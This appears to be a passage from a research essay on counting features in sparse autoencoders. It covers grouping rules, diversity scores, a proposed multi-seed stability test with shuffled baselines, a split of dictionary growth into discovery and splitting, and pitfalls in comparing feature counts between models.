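The related Vendi score replaces the shares with the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix, scaled to sum to 1. *The Vendi Score* (2022) describes it as the effective number of dissimilar items in a sample, and *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) traces the idea to ecology. For the nine composites it gives 4.8, which is closer to six than most of the alternatives are. But with cosine similarities it can't exceed the number of dimensions, so it can't count more features than the layer has neurons. For a similar reason, Bereska and colleagues abandoned a method based on the eigenvalues of the latents' covariance.

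The table compares these counts for the coloured shapes when the SAE has a separate latent for each of the six features and when it has nine composite latents.

| Count | Six separate latents | Nine composites |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 6 | 9 |
| Groups by direction, threshold 0.4 | 6 | 1 |
| Groups by direction, threshold 0.7 | 6 | 9 |
| Groups by co-activation, threshold 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Smallest exact meta-dictionary, no offset | 6 | 5 |
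| Fixed list of the six names | 6 | 6 |
| Similarity-weighted diversity, order 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Vendi score | 6 | 4.8 |

Only the fixed list gets both right, because someone supplied the six names. Even the correct answers for separate latents depend on the settings. "Blue" and "square" fire together on a fifth of the inputs that activate either one, so a co-activation threshold of 0.1 would join all six latents into one family.

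A check for near-duplicates wouldn't reveal the problem. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) measures the share of latents whose similarity to another latent is above 0.9. That share is zero for the nine composites, although none of them matches a true feature.

### A test of stability

A test on a real model could start with one layer, one collection of text and one SAE design. The dictionary sizes should be powers of two over a wide range, as in the series of Peng and colleagues. Over a narrow range, small errors in the counts cause large errors in the exponent. If the count varies by 5% between seeds, the exponent has a standard error of about 0.10 for a single doubling and 0.02 over five doublings. Training several seeds at each size reduces the error further and shows whether the same families recur.

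Larger dictionaries should probably get more training. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a feature to learn it, the data required grow in proportion to the number of features. With a fixed amount of text, the rarest latents in the largest dictionary would be the least trained, and this undertraining could be mistaken for a failure to find stable units.

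The rule for setting L0 should be chosen before counting begins. It could keep L0 the same at every dictionary size, or pick the value at each size that makes the decoder directions overlap least. Neither rule is clearly right, so the best plan is to train dictionaries across a grid of sizes and sparsities and report the exponent under both. Six sizes, three sparsities and five seeds make 90 dictionaries, slightly fewer than Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2.

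Researchers should also fix the grouping rule before counting. They can tune it on artificial data with known answers, including coloured shapes, parents with children, and a circle. They could then plant the same artificial features in the real activations by adding their directions to randomly chosen tokens. If they plant three colours and three shapes, a good rule should find six more units at every dictionary size. This would test the rule under realistic noise, which the artificial data alone can't do.

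A shuffled baseline shows how much of the result comes from the grouping rule. For co-activation, the researcher moves each latent's activations to random tokens, which preserves how often and how strongly it fires but removes any real tendency to fire with others. For decoder directions, the researcher can replace the real vectors with random ones that have the same overall covariance. The researcher then applies the same grouping rule to the baseline. If the number of families still grows at the same rate, the exponent is a product of the rule rather than the model.

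The researcher could also use the baseline to set the threshold, choosing at each dictionary size the lowest one that groups no more than 1% of shuffled latents. The threshold would change with the dictionary, but the rule for choosing it would be fixed in advance.

### Separating discovery from splitting

If every live latent belongs to exactly one family, counting lone latents as families of one, the growth of a dictionary divides neatly into two parts. Let $m$ be the number of live latents and $C$ the number of families, so the average family has $m/C$ members. Since $\ln m = \ln C + \ln(m/C)$, the changes between two sizes satisfy

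$$1 = \frac{\Delta \ln C}{\Delta \ln m} + \frac{\Delta \ln (m/C)}{\Delta \ln m}.$$

The first term is the growth exponent of the number of families, and the second is the growth exponent of their average size. If the grouping is perfect, the first term measures discovery and the second measures splitting.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 16,384 latents form 8,000 families and 32,768 latents form 10,000. As the dictionary grows, the number of families grows with an exponent of 0.32 and their average size with an exponent of 0.68. The net gain of 2,000 families could come from 3,000 new families appearing and 1,000 old ones merging into others, so a report should give both counts. Stitching can check the new families. If adding a family's latents to the smaller dictionary lowers the reconstruction error, the family probably contains something new. If only 2,400 of the 3,000 pass this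 test, the other 600 are likely to be fragments that the grouping missed, and removing them lowers the exponent for the number of families to 0.23.

As with atoms, it is more useful to count only the families above a fixed frequency. The exponent of that count should fall to 0 as the dictionary grows. A family's frequency should be the share of tokens on which at least one member fires, because otherwise splitting changes the result. For example, a latent that fires on one token in 5,000 passes a cut-off of one in 10,000, but if it splits into four equal parts, each fires on one in 20,000 and all four fail.

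The relation Templeton and colleagues found between frequency and live latents suggests that concepts occurring once in 10,000 tokens should start to get their own latents at around 10,000 live latents. A series of dictionaries from 32,768 to 1,048,576 latents would leave some margin, and the count of families above the cut-off should have an exponent near 0 across that range. If the count kept rising much faster than the shuffled baseline, families would not be a stable unit even for common features.

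The same experiment could help decide between the accounts of large dictionaries. If Peng and colleagues are right, splitting should fade in large dictionaries when enough latents can be active, so the average family should stop growing. If Leask and colleagues are right, composites should keep appearing, and planted colours and shapes would reveal them directly. Running the test on Matryoshka SAEs as well would show whether nested training changes the number of families or only keeps the parent latents intact.

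### Comparing two models

An auditor who compares a small model with a larger one should also train both dictionaries on the same text and measure them on the same text. Measuring frequency per passage is safer than measuring it per token, because models divide text into tokens differently. The layers should be at similar relative depths, preferably at several depths. Bereska and colleagues found that the number of effective features in Pythia-70M rose in the early layers, fell in the middle ones and then rose again, so comparing a single pair of layers could make either model appear to have more features.

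Reconstruction quality is harder to match. A larger model usually has longer activation vectors and may need a larger dictionary to explain the same share of the variance. If the dictionaries are the same size, the larger model could seem to have fewer features because its SAE misses more of them. If reconstruction quality is equal, the dictionaries differ in size, and the growth exponent determines how much that changes the count. When one dictionary is four times as large as the other, its count will be 3.5 times as high for a unit with an exponent of 0.9 and 1.15 times as high for a unit with an exponent of 0.1, even if the models are the same.

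The SAE design should also match. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models choose their output language, uses JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma and TopK dictionaries for Qwen and Llama. This is reasonable for finding language-related latents, but a difference in the number of these latents between Gemma and the other two models could come from the SAE design.

The closest published comparison of feature counts across networks found in a brief search is by Bereska and colleagues. They compared small image classifiers with and without adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. Every SAE had four times as many latents as the layer had neurons and an L1 coefficient of 0.1. Adversarial training raised the number of effective features on two-class tasks, at most doubling it, and lowered the number by up to 60% on ten-class tasks.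 Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them.

Bereska and colleagues compare each network with an ordinary one of the same width, so dictionary size can't explain the difference. But the same L1 coefficient doesn't guarantee the same sparsity. If adversarial training doubles the scale of the activations, the squared error grows fourfold while the penalty only doubles, so the penalty is relatively weaker and more latents can be active. Matching L0 would rule out this explanation. They say that their numbers are meaningful only for comparisons under identical settings. In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents fired but $F$ was only 5,600, and elsewhere the same paper gives 10,000 for that layer.

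Equal counts don't show that two models have the same features. Directions can't be compared between models with activation vectors of different lengths, so Peng and colleagues matched latents from Gemini and Nemotron by how they fired on the same texts. Some of the shared latents were very specific, such as those for trade tariffs and the plant genus *Astragalus*. Latents without a match are harder to interpret, because the other model may represent the same feature even if its SAE didn't find it. The London boroughs show how often this can happen. If an auditor finds a latent for some kind of deception in one model but not in another, the next step is to test the second model's behaviour, as Templeton and colleagues did when they asked Claude to name the boroughs.
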